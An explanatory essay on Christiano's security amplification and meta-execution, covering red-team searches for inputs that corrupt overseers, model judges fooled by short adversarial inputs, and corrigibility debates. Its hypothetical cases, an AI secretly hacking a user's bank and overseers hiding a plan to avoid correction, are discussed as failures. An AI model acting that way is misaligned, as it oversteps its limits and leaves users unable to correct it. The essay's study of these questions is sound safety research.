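The limit has to cover everything an overseer reads before answering, because Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages. Suppose an overseer reads a query and three replies, each from a set of 10⁸ messages. There are 10³² possible sequences, more than the number he considered unsafe. To keep the total at 10⁸, each of the four messages would have to come from a set of 100.

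### How long would a search take?

Christiano proposed a brute-force search for simple attacks. A person who writes one query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces roughly 200,000 a year, allowing for some weeks off. Ten people would produce 2 million a year and need 50 years to reach 10⁸.

He expected that people who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. This makes a large difference to the time required:

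| Advantage over random sampling | Time for ten people to match 10⁸ random queries |
|---|---|
| None | 50 years |
| 10 times | 5 years |
| 100 times | 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 18 days |

Christiano concluded that such a test would be easy. Dedicated red teams could run it while training data was being collected, and they would only have to test the candidates that looked like possible attacks. He would have been surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

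Deliberate searching is faster than random sampling only for attacks that people can imagine. A tester might think of threats, flattery and misleading arguments, but nobody would have a reason to try "not playing solitaire" if the overseer's reaction to it had no understandable cause. Finding an attack like that would still take ten people 50 years of random sampling.

A human tester also has to read the candidates, so a successful attack might corrupt the tester. In the discussion under *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, one reader raised a similar problem with a plan to have high-bandwidth overseers design the low-bandwidth ones. If an attack had corrupted the designers, their design might include the attack and corrupt the people who verified it.

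No search of this kind could cover 10³⁰ queries. Even with the full thousandfold advantage, ten people would cover the equivalent of 2 billion random queries a year, so they would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to finish.

### If the overseer is a language model

Developers could run the search much faster if a language model took the human's place. A system that handles 1,000 queries a second would test 10⁸ queries in about 28 hours. Companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each query and its answer together use 200 tokens, the search would take 20 billion tokens. That would cost $20,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or $200,000 at $10 per million.

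A larger budget allows only slightly longer messages. At the lower price, $1 billion pays for 5 × 10¹² queries, enough to test every 42-bit message. That also covers every combination of three words from a list of 10,000, while combinations of two words take only 10⁸ queries. Testing 10³⁰ queries would cost $2 × 10²⁶, more than a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

The cost also rises if the model gives different answers to the same query. A single test would probably miss an attack that works 1% of the time. The tester would have to run each query about 300 times to have a 95% chance of catching it, which would raise the cost from $20,000 to $6 million.

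Someone or something must then judge 10⁸ answers. In Christiano's account, a cooperative overseer is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. The judge therefore has to notice lies, omissions and disobedience, as well as answers that might corrupt the next overseer. This is easy in column addition, where each query has one right answer. But if an overseer replies "yes" to "does [document] allow [action]?", a judge who sees only those words can't tell whether the answer is true, let alone whether a false answer was a mistake or sabotage.

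The judge must also raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flags one answer in a thousand, people have 100,000 harmless answers to review, which would take one person about 21 working weeks at 30 seconds each. Missed attacks are harder to deal with. More testing can make up for a judge that misses half of all attacks at random, but no amount of testing will find a kind of attack that the judge always misses. A judge that is another copy of the overseer could easily have this problem.

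Saunders suggested that limiting what each overseer sees could also make it harder for the group to detect and avoid a malicious input.

Short inputs can mislead the language models that developers now use as judges. In 2023, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* described all existing machine learning systems as vulnerable to adversarial attack. Christiano's estimate of 10⁸ was for a careful human, and his argument does not support applying it to a model. For a model, kᴬ could be lower than k⁰. The simplest attacks would then be among the foundational queries, and the overseers could not remove them by splitting the task further.

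A misled judge may still be cooperating and have made a mistake. This distinction matters less during training, where misleading answers get more reward either way. The rarity of a query among humans also offers little protection, because a program trying millions of variations could easily find a string of symbols that no person would think of.

A fixed input set still helps, because developers can leave out meaningless strings such as "qzxvk" and test whatever remains. They can then remove any message that makes the model fail, provided the overseers can work without it. Without "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", for example, overseers might be unable to judge arguments in pieces. Distillation also produces a new model each round, possibly with new weaknesses, so developers would have to repeat the test. At $20,000 a test, 20 rounds would cost $400,000.

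## How can a task be done when nobody sees the whole of it?

Low-bandwidth overseers see only short messages, so they need a way to work on a thirty-page lease without any one of them reading all of it. Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent carry out the process of deciding on an answer. Each copy handles one small step, whereas in an ordinary system a single agent receives the question and decides on the answer.

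### Messages and pointers

In meta-execution, a message is a short text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents who can answer questions. Those messages can contain pointers too, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size.

An overseer first sees only one message. They can then open a pointer, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked the question.

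Suppose a clinic wants to return its leased scanner after five years. An overseer receives the query "does [document] allow [action]?" and asks an assistant what kind of action [action] is, and the assistant replies "ending an agreement early". The overseer then asks another assistant which part of [document] covers this. That assistant can't read the thirty-page lease either, so they split it into clauses, have others check them, and reply with a pointer, "[clause]". The overseer asks a third assistant what [clause] requires, and the assistant replies "giving [notice] and paying [fee]".

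The overseer can now answer "yes, after giving [notice] and paying [fee]" without ever learning the length of the notice period or the amount of the fee. Whoever receives the answer can open [fee], or send it unopened to someone who compares it with the clinic's budget.

Pointers to agents work in a similar way. Suppose [judge] is an agent who can tell which of two prices is larger, and an overseer must find the smallest price in a list. The overseer can ask an assistant for the smallest price in the rest of the list, then ask [judge] to compare the reply with the first price. The assistant does the same with the shorter list. The group can search a list of any length, although only copies of [judge] read a price.

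### From the first question to the final action

The first overseer, at the top of the tree, sees a question like "what should an agent in state [x] do after receiving input [y]?" Here [x] points to the system's memory and [y] points to the user's message, so even this overseer sees none of the user's words.

Christiano described meta-execution as combining several ideas with "a level of indirection", but didn't explain the phrase. In *What does meta-execution without indirection look like?*, Donovan guessed that it refers to this general first question. Without indirection, the first overseer would receive the user's actual question. Donovan suggested that the tree of assistants mainly makes the group more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. The point about security fits Christiano's argument, since an attacker has less control over what each overseer reads.

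The final answer is also a message with pointers, and a program has to turn it into text. The program can ask for the first character, then for that character's numerical code, then whether the code is zero and whether it is even or odd. Reading the letter Y, whose code is 89, takes 15 questions if the program halves the number after each round. Each question has only two acceptable replies, so the program can ask again if it receives anything else.

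Under Christiano's rule, nobody can change a message once it exists. An overseer who sorts a list returns a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the original list. If overseers could alter shared storage, each would have to know what all the others expected to find there. Because they can't, an overseer only has to give an accurate and helpful reply.

The same rule applies to agents. After an agent answers a query, the system keeps one version that remembers the exchange and one from before it. The next query can go to the earlier version, which limits how many messages any version has read in a row.

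Christiano also suggested giving each task a budget, such as 10⁹ operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and an overseer who sends a query must pass on part of the remaining budget. An overseer who runs out must reply at once, although the reply can be a request for more.

### Working out what a sentence means

In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano sketched how overseers could find the meaning of a sentence that none of them had read. Wei Dai supplied the example, a twenty-word sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time".

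The first overseer sees only the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [X]?" They go through every way of cutting the list in two and, for each cut, ask for the most plausible meanings of each part. They then pair every meaning of the first part with every meaning of the second, and ask what each pair could mean when joined and how plausible the result is. Other overseers can handle the parts the same way until they reach single words.

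One of the cuts comes after "class". Christiano didn't write out the meanings on either side of it, but a short version might look like this:

| Phrase | Candidate meanings |
|---|---|
| First | A1: some of the undisciplined pupils in a school class |
| | A2: some of the undisciplined children from his social class |
| Second | B1: were unable to stay motionless in a seat for long |
| | B2: were, even then, unable to sit for long |

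These make four pairs. To join a pair, an overseer works with descriptions of the two meanings. In Christiano's sketch, the first phrase is "a noun phrase whose use implies [x] and that refers to [y]". For A1, [x] might be that the class has some undisciplined pupils, and [y] some of those pupils. The second is a verb phrase whose use implies [z] and that describes its subject as satisfying [w]. For B1, [z] might be that somebody expected the pupils to sit still, and [w] their inability to do so.

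Joining them gives a phrase, and anyone who uses it implies [x] and [z] and asserts that [y] satisfies [w]. An overseer can take this step without knowing that the sentence is about children.

The group must then check how plausible each combined meaning is. Christiano suggested looking at its consequences, how likely someone would be to want to say it, and other ways of saying the same thing. A1 with B1 is plausible because people often complain about restless pupils. A2 is less plausible because a writer who meant social class would probably have written "of his class". B2 is also less plausible because "still couldn't sit" would have been the natural wording. With a larger tree, overseers could also search databases to see how often people use each construction.

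Three of the overseers involved would see the following:

| Task | What the overseer sees | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meaning of the sentence | "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [X]?" | All twenty words |
| Find the meanings of one word | "still" | The other nineteen words |
| Join two meanings | Descriptions of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, with pointers [x], [y], [z] and [w] | Who the sentence is about and what they couldn't do |

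The selected meaning is that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, while others perhaps could. But the writer may have meant that the undisciplined children generally couldn't sit still. The overseers are unlikely to find this reading by joining phrases, because "some of the" normally refers to part of a group.

Christiano thought the overseers would have to go much deeper to find the looser meaning. They might find it in a very large database, or by searching for meanings close to the literal one that a writer could have confused with it. The words don't strictly express such a meaning, which counts against it, but people may be more likely to want to say it, which would count in its favor. Christiano also allowed that he might have missed a grammatical route to it, since he hadn't parsed the whole sentence by hand. The overseers have to do a great deal of work to find both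 meanings, which a person who reads all twenty words can see in a moment.

### How large the tree becomes

Christiano described doing the whole tree as exponentially slow. To see how fast it grows, count one call for each phrase whose meaning someone has to find and one call for each cut whose two sides someone has to join. A phrase of n words has n − 1 possible cuts, and each cut produces two shorter phrases and one join. If T(n) is the number of calls for n words and nobody reuses an answer, then T(1) = 1 and:

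T(n) = n + 2[T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)]

This gives T(n) = (3ⁿ − 1)/2, so each extra word roughly triples the work. Much of that work is repetition, because the same short phrase appears in many longer ones. A sentence of n words contains only n(n + 1)/2 different phrases, which need (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6 joins in total.

| Words | Calls with no reuse | Calls if every answer is stored |
|---|---|---|
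| 5 | 121 | 35 |
| 10 | 29,524 | 220 |
| 20 | 1.7 billion | 1,540 |
| 40 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 11,480 |

Without reusing stored answers, the system would use up Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ operations on Wei Dai's sentence before producing an answer. Storing answers is safe in this design because messages never change, so a correct answer about a phrase stays correct.

The last column is still too optimistic. It counts each join as one call, but checking whether a meaning is plausible can lead to open-ended questions about schools, children and what writers usually intend. Those questions vary from sentence to sentence, and stored answers help only when exactly the same query comes up again.

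### How distillation could cut the cost

A distilled model can answer queries that only resemble its training examples. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. Here, those solutions would be the meanings of shorter phrases.

Suppose developers already have a model that can give the meanings of phrases of up to 19 words and join them. An overseer given a 20-word sentence can try cutting it in two at each of 19 places. Each cut takes two calls for the phrases and one to join them, so trying all 19 takes 57 calls. A new model trained on enough answers produced this way can learn to handle 20 words in one step.

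Developers could start with single words and add one word in each round. This would take 19 rounds, and producing one training example of each length from 2 to 20 words would take 570 calls in total. With 10,000 examples of each length, the total would be 5.7 million calls, about 0.3% of the calls in the full tree for a single 20-word sentence. This reduction depends on the model learning each step well and on developers checking that errors don't build up from round to round.

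The tree of subtasks can therefore be far too large for anyone to run. Christiano's condition was that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task, and some tasks may not meet this condition.

A distilled model has to process everything a pointer refers to at once, so Christiano proposed training it on a compressed form of the tree of messages. Overseers could unpack this form to check the model's work. The model receives the whole phrase, even though each overseer sees only a small part of it.

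Wei Dai asked why the method would still need people if overseers follow a slow but explicit procedure. A program could follow it too, and developers might find another way to speed it up. Christiano agreed that another way would be fine if the result could compete with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. He didn't know of any such way, and he thought that people limited to small inputs could still do much more than hand-written rules.

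### Narrowing the view in stages

Overseers can break a long message into single words in stages. Suppose a message has 1,000 words, in 50 sentences of 20 words each. In the first round, the overseers split the message into sentences, and a person reads each whole sentence. The same group can also take a single sentence as its task and split it into words. Developers train a model to imitate the group on both kinds of task.

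In the second round, copies of this model replace the people. They split the long message into sentences as before, and each copy gets one sentence. But the model has learned to treat a sentence as a group of people would if each of them had read only a word or a short phrase. After two rounds, the answer to a 1,000-word message depends on judgments about single words or short phrases, although no single round divided the message that finely.

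The protection also comes in stages. If the lease's persuasive paragraph works only when read whole, splitting the lease into sentences should stop it in the first round. The magic phrase "not playing solitaire" fits inside one sentence, so it could still work until the second round. Christiano pointed out that overseers can be more careful with smaller tasks. They might examine one word in several ways, which would be too much work to do for every word of a long message in a single round.

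The group gets worse at some tasks as the pieces shrink. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepted this loss for tasks like translation, where people rely on seeing whole sentences.

### Tracing a mistake

Suppose the user tells the group that it chose the wrong meaning for a sentence. Somebody then has to find the step that went wrong, even though nobody saw the whole process. Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, comparing it with debugging ordinary translation software. A programmer can notice that the output of one step makes no sense, then check the steps that produced it. An overseer who sees only pointers can't tell at a glance whether an output makes sense.

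Another participant suggested working backwards from the top of the tree, where the user has now supplied the right answer. At each step, an overseer would ask what changes to the replies would have made the result more correct, then follow those replies down to the next level. This resembles backpropagation, the method that adjusts the connections in a neural network after an error. Since each step needs only one visit, a single pass would take about as much work as the original run of the tree.

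Wei Dai thought this would be difficult when the overseers had compared two possible meanings. One large branch of the tree might have estimated how likely the first meaning was, and another how likely the second was. The mistake could be anywhere in either branch, and several changes could each produce the right answer.

Christiano didn't expect to repair trees this way, and preferred to add each failure to a collection of past experience that overseers could consult. In an example from the same discussion, the system breaks a vase because no overseer knew that it was fragile. The system then records that vases are breakable, and the next overseer who looks up "vase" handles vases with care. This works only if someone can tell which missing fact caused the accident. As records build up, overseers also need a way to find the relevant ones, because checking every record at every step would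 be too slow.

### Can meta-execution work on its own?

When Christiano wrote about security amplification in 2016, he was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all. He had tried it in a programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him more optimistic about his claims, though he was unsure whether it offered a practical way to automate programming soon.

Christiano later noted, without giving a reason, that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He still found the basic approach plausible, and "on its own" does not rule out using meta-execution as part of a larger method.

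In comments from 2018, Christiano described one difficulty that might explain the change. Machine learning can find a rule that predicts well even though nobody can identify any structure in it. His example was a random circuit with 20 logic gates inside a sealed box. People can test inputs and observe outputs, but at some point they have to guess and check, however cleverly they divide the work.

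Overseers can't reproduce such a rule by reasoning through explicit steps, so they would fall behind a system that uses it. They could search for procedures that happen to give good results, but Christiano warned that this would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning. He thought the group would need a safe version of each such rule and a separate argument that the rule was safe. He said he had mostly been thinking about problems of this kind, but he didn't connect them to the note, so they are only a possible explanation.

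## What knowledge and judgment does a narrow view lose?

An experienced translator can turn a French sentence into good English without being able to explain every choice. Wei Dai used this example to show what a group loses when nobody reads the whole task. The translator has seen many French sentences beside their English versions and has learned to predict one from the other. They may only be able to use that learning by reading a sentence and translating it. If five overseers each see two words of a ten-word sentence, they may be unable to use most of their knowledge of French, even if they all know it well.

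### A translator who cannot read the sentence

The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" means that a woman failed to turn up for a meeting, though it mentions a rabbit. An overseer who sees only "lapin" will translate it as "rabbit". A dictionary of idioms would correct that mistake, but the translator must also choose between "she stood me up", "she never came" and "she left me waiting", depending on who is speaking and how much they minded. Someone who has read the whole letter the sentence comes from may choose at once and struggle to say why.

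Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep dividing tasks, though he expected the quality of translation to fall. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able only to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. He called the overseer in such a system "impoverished" because they could respond only to the billion most common queries.

He did not conclude that the group would always translate badly. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he suggested that overseers could work out the meaning of the French text phrase by phrase, as with the sentence about the undisciplined children, and then look for English that expresses it. They could ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, and record its connotations as well as its literal meaning.

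The only way Wei Dai could see for such a group to match the best translation software was for the overseers to carry out its calculations by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" who makes no use of what they know about French. Christiano replied that the group need not copy the software. If another method gave better translations, developers could train a model on those.

Translating by explicit rules requires somebody to supply a theory of language. People who hear "some of the guests have left" understand that others are still there, even if they don't know that linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating it. Overseers who work from explicit rules would need that concept or one like it, and Wei Dai pointed out that linguists may not have found every concept the work requires. All the overseers would then lack the same concepts. Saunders agreed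 that running the task several times with random variations would not fix this kind of error, though feedback on the finished translation might.

A theory can also be harder to learn than the skill it replaces. Wei Dai noted in 2018 that machine learning could produce a translator but, as far as he knew, not a system that translated by applying linguistics. A group that needed linguistics to translate would then fail Christiano's condition that the subtasks must not be much harder to learn than the task itself. Translation is a weaker example now that language models can discuss grammar as well as translate. But the problem could arise with any skill that is easier to copy than to explain.

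### Which skills can people turn into rules?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge "tacit" when people cannot fully put it into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. By contrast, a schoolchild can state the whole method of column addition.

Even if a person can't explain a skill, an explicit method might still give the same results. Christiano tested this idea informally with a game about pictures, and Saunders quotes his description of it in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Two debaters disagree about what an image shows and try to convince a judge. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other objects, the first supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from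 the background. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel.

After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that an amplified group could classify images by following the same tree of claims up from the pixels.

Three rounds of a game are weak evidence, and the game makes the group's task look easier than it is. A debater who can see the whole picture recognises the cat as anyone would, then looks for claims to support that answer. Low-bandwidth overseers would have to work out from the pixels that the picture contains ears. If each exchange halves the area in dispute, the debaters can narrow a picture of 10,000 pixels to one pixel in 14 exchanges. A group that doesn't know what it is looking for may have to examine all 10,000 and try many ways of combining them. The game is therefore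 better evidence that people can check a tacit judgment in small pieces than that they can make one that way.

### Knowing what a user means

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that dividing a task could also keep overseers from using their knowledge of how to be helpful. An overseer who breaks down a request has to understand what it means, know how to carry it out, and try to help the user while keeping the user in control. People may do all of this partly with knowledge they cannot inspect.

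He compared the brain to a large neural network, which can use what it has learned only when it receives the kind of input it was trained on. A translator needs a sentence with its context, and someone trying to be helpful needs an ordinary request from a person whose background and situation they know something about.

Suppose the clinic's manager writes, "Get us out of the scanner lease as cheaply as you can." A colleague would know that the manager doesn't want to cancel the forty scans booked for next week or invent a safety complaint to avoid the fee. Overseers who receive "find the lowest-cost way to end [agreement]" might recommend either, which would answer the query correctly but misunderstand what the manager wants.

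Wei Dai tried to describe what he does when he is being helpful. He builds a picture of the user from what he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for a course of action that respects the request and the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. He could name these activities but could not state the general knowledge of people he used, how he built the picture, or how he weighed one consideration against another.

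Ambiguity makes the problem worse, because someone with a shallow understanding of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings. Wei Dai expected the restricted overseers to take requests too literally without realising it, so they would not know when to ask the user for clarification.

According to Saunders, an overseer who sees only one word still understands it and can imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous. But they may not learn whether any of those sentences resembles the real one, so their answer has to be the same whatever else the user wrote. The group must use an explicit procedure elsewhere to relate the imagined sentences to the real one.

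A high-bandwidth overseer also makes difficult decisions more easily. Saunders imagined giving a very capable person a summary of the relevant factors and relying on their judgment. That person might choose well enough without a theory of how to make decisions.

### Could outside teachers fill the gap?

Christiano hoped that a group without a skill could learn it from the world. An amplified system could read books, study recordings and consult human experts, then store what it learned and use it in later tasks. He acknowledged that the system would have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks. Learning this way would not remove the security problem, but it might separate that problem from the agent's training.

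Wei Dai thought the same difficulty would arise with the people the system learns from. Suppose the system wants to learn what clinic managers object to. It could show an experienced manager whole cases, including long arguments that it has found or written, but one of those arguments might corrupt the manager, and the system would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness. A manager who sees only a few words at a time cannot use their tacit knowledge, so the system will not learn what it needs.

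He also questioned what the overseers would contribute. If they can do little more than carry out literal instructions, and the system gets its understanding of people from outside material, developers might as well train an ordinary machine learning system on that material.

The dilemma is strongest if size is the only way to tell whether a message is safe. When another participant asked why the size of the pieces mattered so much, the reply was that an input can be considered safe for many reasons, and that Christiano's essay had relied on one of them, simplicity. For example, a manager could read whole cases that colleagues wrote before the system existed, with little risk that the system had designed them to mislead. This would not work for situations that arise only after the system has become powerful.

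One advantage of separating the teachers from the overseers is that a message that corrupts a teacher affects only one person, while one that corrupts an overseer may affect every copy. But a teacher's bad lesson could still reach every copy if the system stores it and they all use it.

Wei Dai also worried about how soon a restricted system could understand what people care about. People inherit some of this understanding and add to it over a lifetime. The system would have to acquire it from a very different starting point, which he thought might require superhuman speed or intelligence. A system of roughly human ability might therefore have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant.

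Christiano did not expect that result. He thought a system's ability to predict people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how developers used the model, rather than on the early rounds of amplification. He also considered understanding the user only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. And he thought a system that could not do something well could report this or hand the decision to someone else.

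Wei Dai replied that a system needs good judgment to know when to do this. If overseers improvise a way to learn what users value without a theory behind it, they may not know where it stops working. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors can be hard, but saw no reason to expect a simple, consistent mistake such as overconfidence.

### The AI that hacks a bank

Wei Dai gave an example in which an AI's ignorance about its user leads to serious harm. In it, he asks an AI to make some money for him, and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that this is against his morals. Dai wanted to know whether such an AI counts as corrigible.

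Christiano did not consider it a failure of corrigibility, because the AI was trying to help and made a mistake. He thought no method could prevent every such mistake, but that a competent system could easily avoid this one. His answer would change if the AI hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought developers had a better chance of preventing these actions because an AI has to do them on purpose.

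Saunders classified the same case the opposite way. He used "intent corrigibility" to mean that a system does not deliberately seek bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility" to mean that its actions turn out well and leave the user in control. He saw the hack as a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough picture of the user's morals and pursued it too hard without asking any questions. In his example of a failure of consequence, a user accepts hacking as long as it doesn't lead to jail, but the AI underestimates the police and the user is arrested.

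Saunders suspected that showing overseers more would make them competent but leave their intentions open to corruption, while showing them much less would do the reverse. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make them both competent enough and secure enough against corruption.

Christiano could tolerate some mistakes because he hoped that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which a system moves towards what its users want. Even an AI that knows its user's preferences only roughly can know that the user would like the AI's successors to know them better, so it would help people find and correct its errors. He thought the hack was not nearly serious enough to push a system out of this range.

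*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. An AI that is not corrigible has reasons to interfere with that work. People also can't fix faults they don't know about. In the bank case, if the AI hacks the bank without leaving a trace and sees nothing worth reporting, the user won't know there is a mistake to correct, even though the AI has not tried to deceive anyone.

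### Two meanings of "corrigible"

The disagreement over the bank came partly from different understandings of the word "corrigible". In an earlier post, Christiano had called an agent corrigible if it helps its user do several things, including clarify their preferences and remain in effective control of their resources. Wei Dai took this to mean that the agent must be able to understand the user nearly as well as a typical human can. Christiano had meant only that the agent helps with these things as well as it can.

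If a new assistant at the clinic books the wrong engineer, reports the mistake and asks how to avoid it next time, the assistant is corrigible in Christiano's sense. Wei Dai originally read corrigibility as also requiring the assistant to be good at working out what the manager wants.

Wei Dai conceded that he had seriously misunderstood the term and added a note warning readers at the top of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Christiano called his own earlier post unclear and said he still had no simple definition. He thought Wei Dai's argument was a reasonable response to what he had published, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current plan.

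Christiano conceded that a small core of reasoning, meaning a limited set of queries whose answers the group reuses, could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He thought a few rounds of amplification would not be enough either, and that the system would probably have to gather information from the world. He hoped the system would understand users better as it grew, without ever starting to work against them.

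Wei Dai withdrew his claim about what Christiano meant by corrigibility, but still doubted whether the system would be useful. He asked how much a restricted overseer could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and protect their interests against competing AI systems. He thought most people who hear "aligned" don't imagine an AI that hacks a bank when asked to make money.

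Christiano defined alignment as building an AI that tries to do what its user wants, and acknowledged that the phrase is ambiguous. He meant an AI that aims at "whatever the user wants", even if it is wrong about what that is, rather than one that aims at the particular things the user does in fact want. On his definition, an AI that fails to notice that its simulations contain suffering minds has made a moral error but may still be aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, because its secrecy shows that it knows people would object.

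He also distinguished alignment from corrigibility. An AI that accurately pursued its user's long-term values would be aligned, but it might not be corrigible, because it might take power away from the user for a while to grow faster or keep the user safe.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, proposed a broader definition of alignment. He wanted systems that could do ambitious things without accidentally causing anything terrible by their operators' standards, including standards the operators had never stated. This definition makes tacit knowledge part of the alignment problem, while Christiano treated most of it as a question of competence. Wei Dai warned that readers used to the broader meaning would think Christiano's approach was meant to solve more problems than it was.

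### Does an AI have to generalise as people do?

Alex Zhu doubted that good intentions would be enough for an assistant with wide responsibilities, and he gave examples of people who need to convey something they cannot easily put into words. As he remembered the story, Google's founders wanted a chief executive who was technical, brilliant and "a hippie at heart", which would be hard to explain to a conventional manager. He also said that a start-up may interview its users and still understand only a tenth of what matters to them.

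Zhu's clearest example was an awkward friend who goes on a date with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them when stuck for an answer. Telling the friend to leave the slips at home is easy, but explaining what was wrong with them well enough to prevent similar mistakes is much harder. Zhu feared that a user's judgment would be badly distorted if it had to pass through many well-meaning assistants who lacked this sort of understanding.

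One requirement he described is that when the user would consider an action high-impact, such an assistant should recognise it as high-impact with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, so that it knows to check first. If there are many such actions, ε must be very small. If ε is 1% and 500 high-impact actions come up independently, the assistant will miss five on average and has less than a 1% chance of catching them all. If ε is one in 10,000, it still has about a 5% chance of missing at least one.

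Zhu thought that an assistant could apply this test in new situations only if it saw the world as the user did. Christiano answered that the examples show how much people know implicitly, but don't show that an AI has to think as people do to be safe. He did not want safety to depend on predicting in detail how a system would behave in unfamiliar situations. Developers could still hope to prevent the system from deliberately doing harm in those situations, even if it handled them less well than a person would.

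Zhu conceded that the need for human-like judgment depends on the task. An AI that plays Go or proves theorems can be safe without it, and some broad tasks may divide into narrow ones of that kind. He worried about open-ended work that does not divide this way, where he expected well-intentioned mistakes to cause catastrophes by default. Christiano thought that subtle mistakes with such large effects would be rare.

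Christiano and Zhu also disagreed about a list of mistakes. Christiano had asked Bensinger whether any of them counted as alignment failures. In one, an AI gives in to a threat to blow up the world, and in another it makes a binding agreement that its users would later regret. Zhu said that an AI should consult its user before taking any of these actions. Christiano thought this would usually be easy. He argued that it may take great skill to tell which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that a promise covering all of one's future behaviour is important. In his view, simple arguments about what cannot be undone and how many resources are at stake would identify most such cases. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very intelligent in some ways and implausibly stupid in others.

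Wei Dai did not find it implausible that a system could become powerful before it understood people well, since work divided into small pieces might reach a high standard in some areas after a few rounds of amplification and take many more in others. Christiano's test would probably stop the clinic's system from cancelling the lease without asking, because cancellation is expensive and hard to reverse. A misread request may have no such warning signs. If the manager writes "move Friday's scans to the other site" and the overseers choose the wrong site, every step looks routine to them until the patients arrive.

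## What can an overseer's manual supply?

A rule written in advance might have prevented the clinic's mistake with Friday's scans. The rule could require overseers to list every site that "the other site" might mean whenever a request mentions it, and to ask the manager if there is more than one. An overseer who sees only a few words could follow this rule even without the experience to think of it.

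Saunders proposed to supply this kind of help through precomputation, the thinking people do before the system runs. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he pointed out that overseers have strict limits while they work but that their preparation can be unlimited. Developers could spend a long time training them in AI safety. They could also write an overseer's manual with a checklist for behaving corrigibly, including ways a task might be misread once it is split into small pieces. Finally, they could red-team the overseers before they start work.

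Saunders expected the preparation to be safe because people would do it in normal circumstances. People writing a manual can read whole cases, argue with colleagues and spend months on one rule before a powerful system exists that could mislead them.

Saunders also thought preparation changed what critics should ask. He wanted to know whether a community of AI researchers, with plenty of time, could train someone who had 15 minutes and a group of assistants to find an ambiguity in a query. Critics had been asking whether that person would notice it. He agreed that such training seemed hard and might fail, and wanted experiments to settle the question.

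Overseers could consult the manual while they work without weakening the limit on inputs. Suppose an overseer receives one of 10⁸ possible queries and opens the page that covers it. The page depends only on the query, so there are still only 10⁸ combinations of query and page. An attacker gains no new control over what the overseer reads, unless someone can edit the manual while the system is running. However, a mistake on a page will affect every overseer who uses it.

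### Where the safety comes from

Saunders later compared three ways to fill the human's place in HCH. In one, a hired worker with good intentions answers short questions without special preparation. In another, a research team writes out 100 million queries, with subqueries for each and simple code to combine the replies. In the third, the team writes a manual, the worker studies it, and the team monitors the worker's answers.

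Saunders regarded the worker with the manual as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too large to write. He compared this to translation. Nobody could list a German version of every possible ten-word English sentence, but a person can learn to translate any of them.

He thought the worker's good intentions were not enough on their own to justify trusting HCH, because a group of well-meaning people could still hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. If a team prepares the manual, the case for safety can also rest on the team's knowledge of AI safety, its experiments with people who follow the manual, and anything it can prove about the system.

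### One entry in the manual

Suppose the clinic's manager asks what to do about the scanner lease. An overseer might split this into "what are the user's values?" and "what action is best according to those values?" Saunders used this pair in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* as an example of a split that is not corrigible, though both subqueries look helpful. The first reply only approximates the manager's values, and the overseers who answer the second subquery look for whatever action scores highest on that description, even where it is wrong.

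These overseers may also have a reason to keep the manager uninformed. Saunders considered a case where they understand the manager better than the overseers who wrote the description do. They could then predict that the manager would correct the description after seeing the plan, and that the correction would lead to an action with a lower score, which they could avoid by hiding the plan.

Saunders asked whether the split would be acceptable if both groups understood the manager equally well, or if the overseers searched less hard for the best action. Christiano replied that asking which behaviour is best according to a set of values would never be reliably corrigible, no matter how good the description or how mild the search. He recommended instead asking what to do, given that [V] is the best guess about the user's values.

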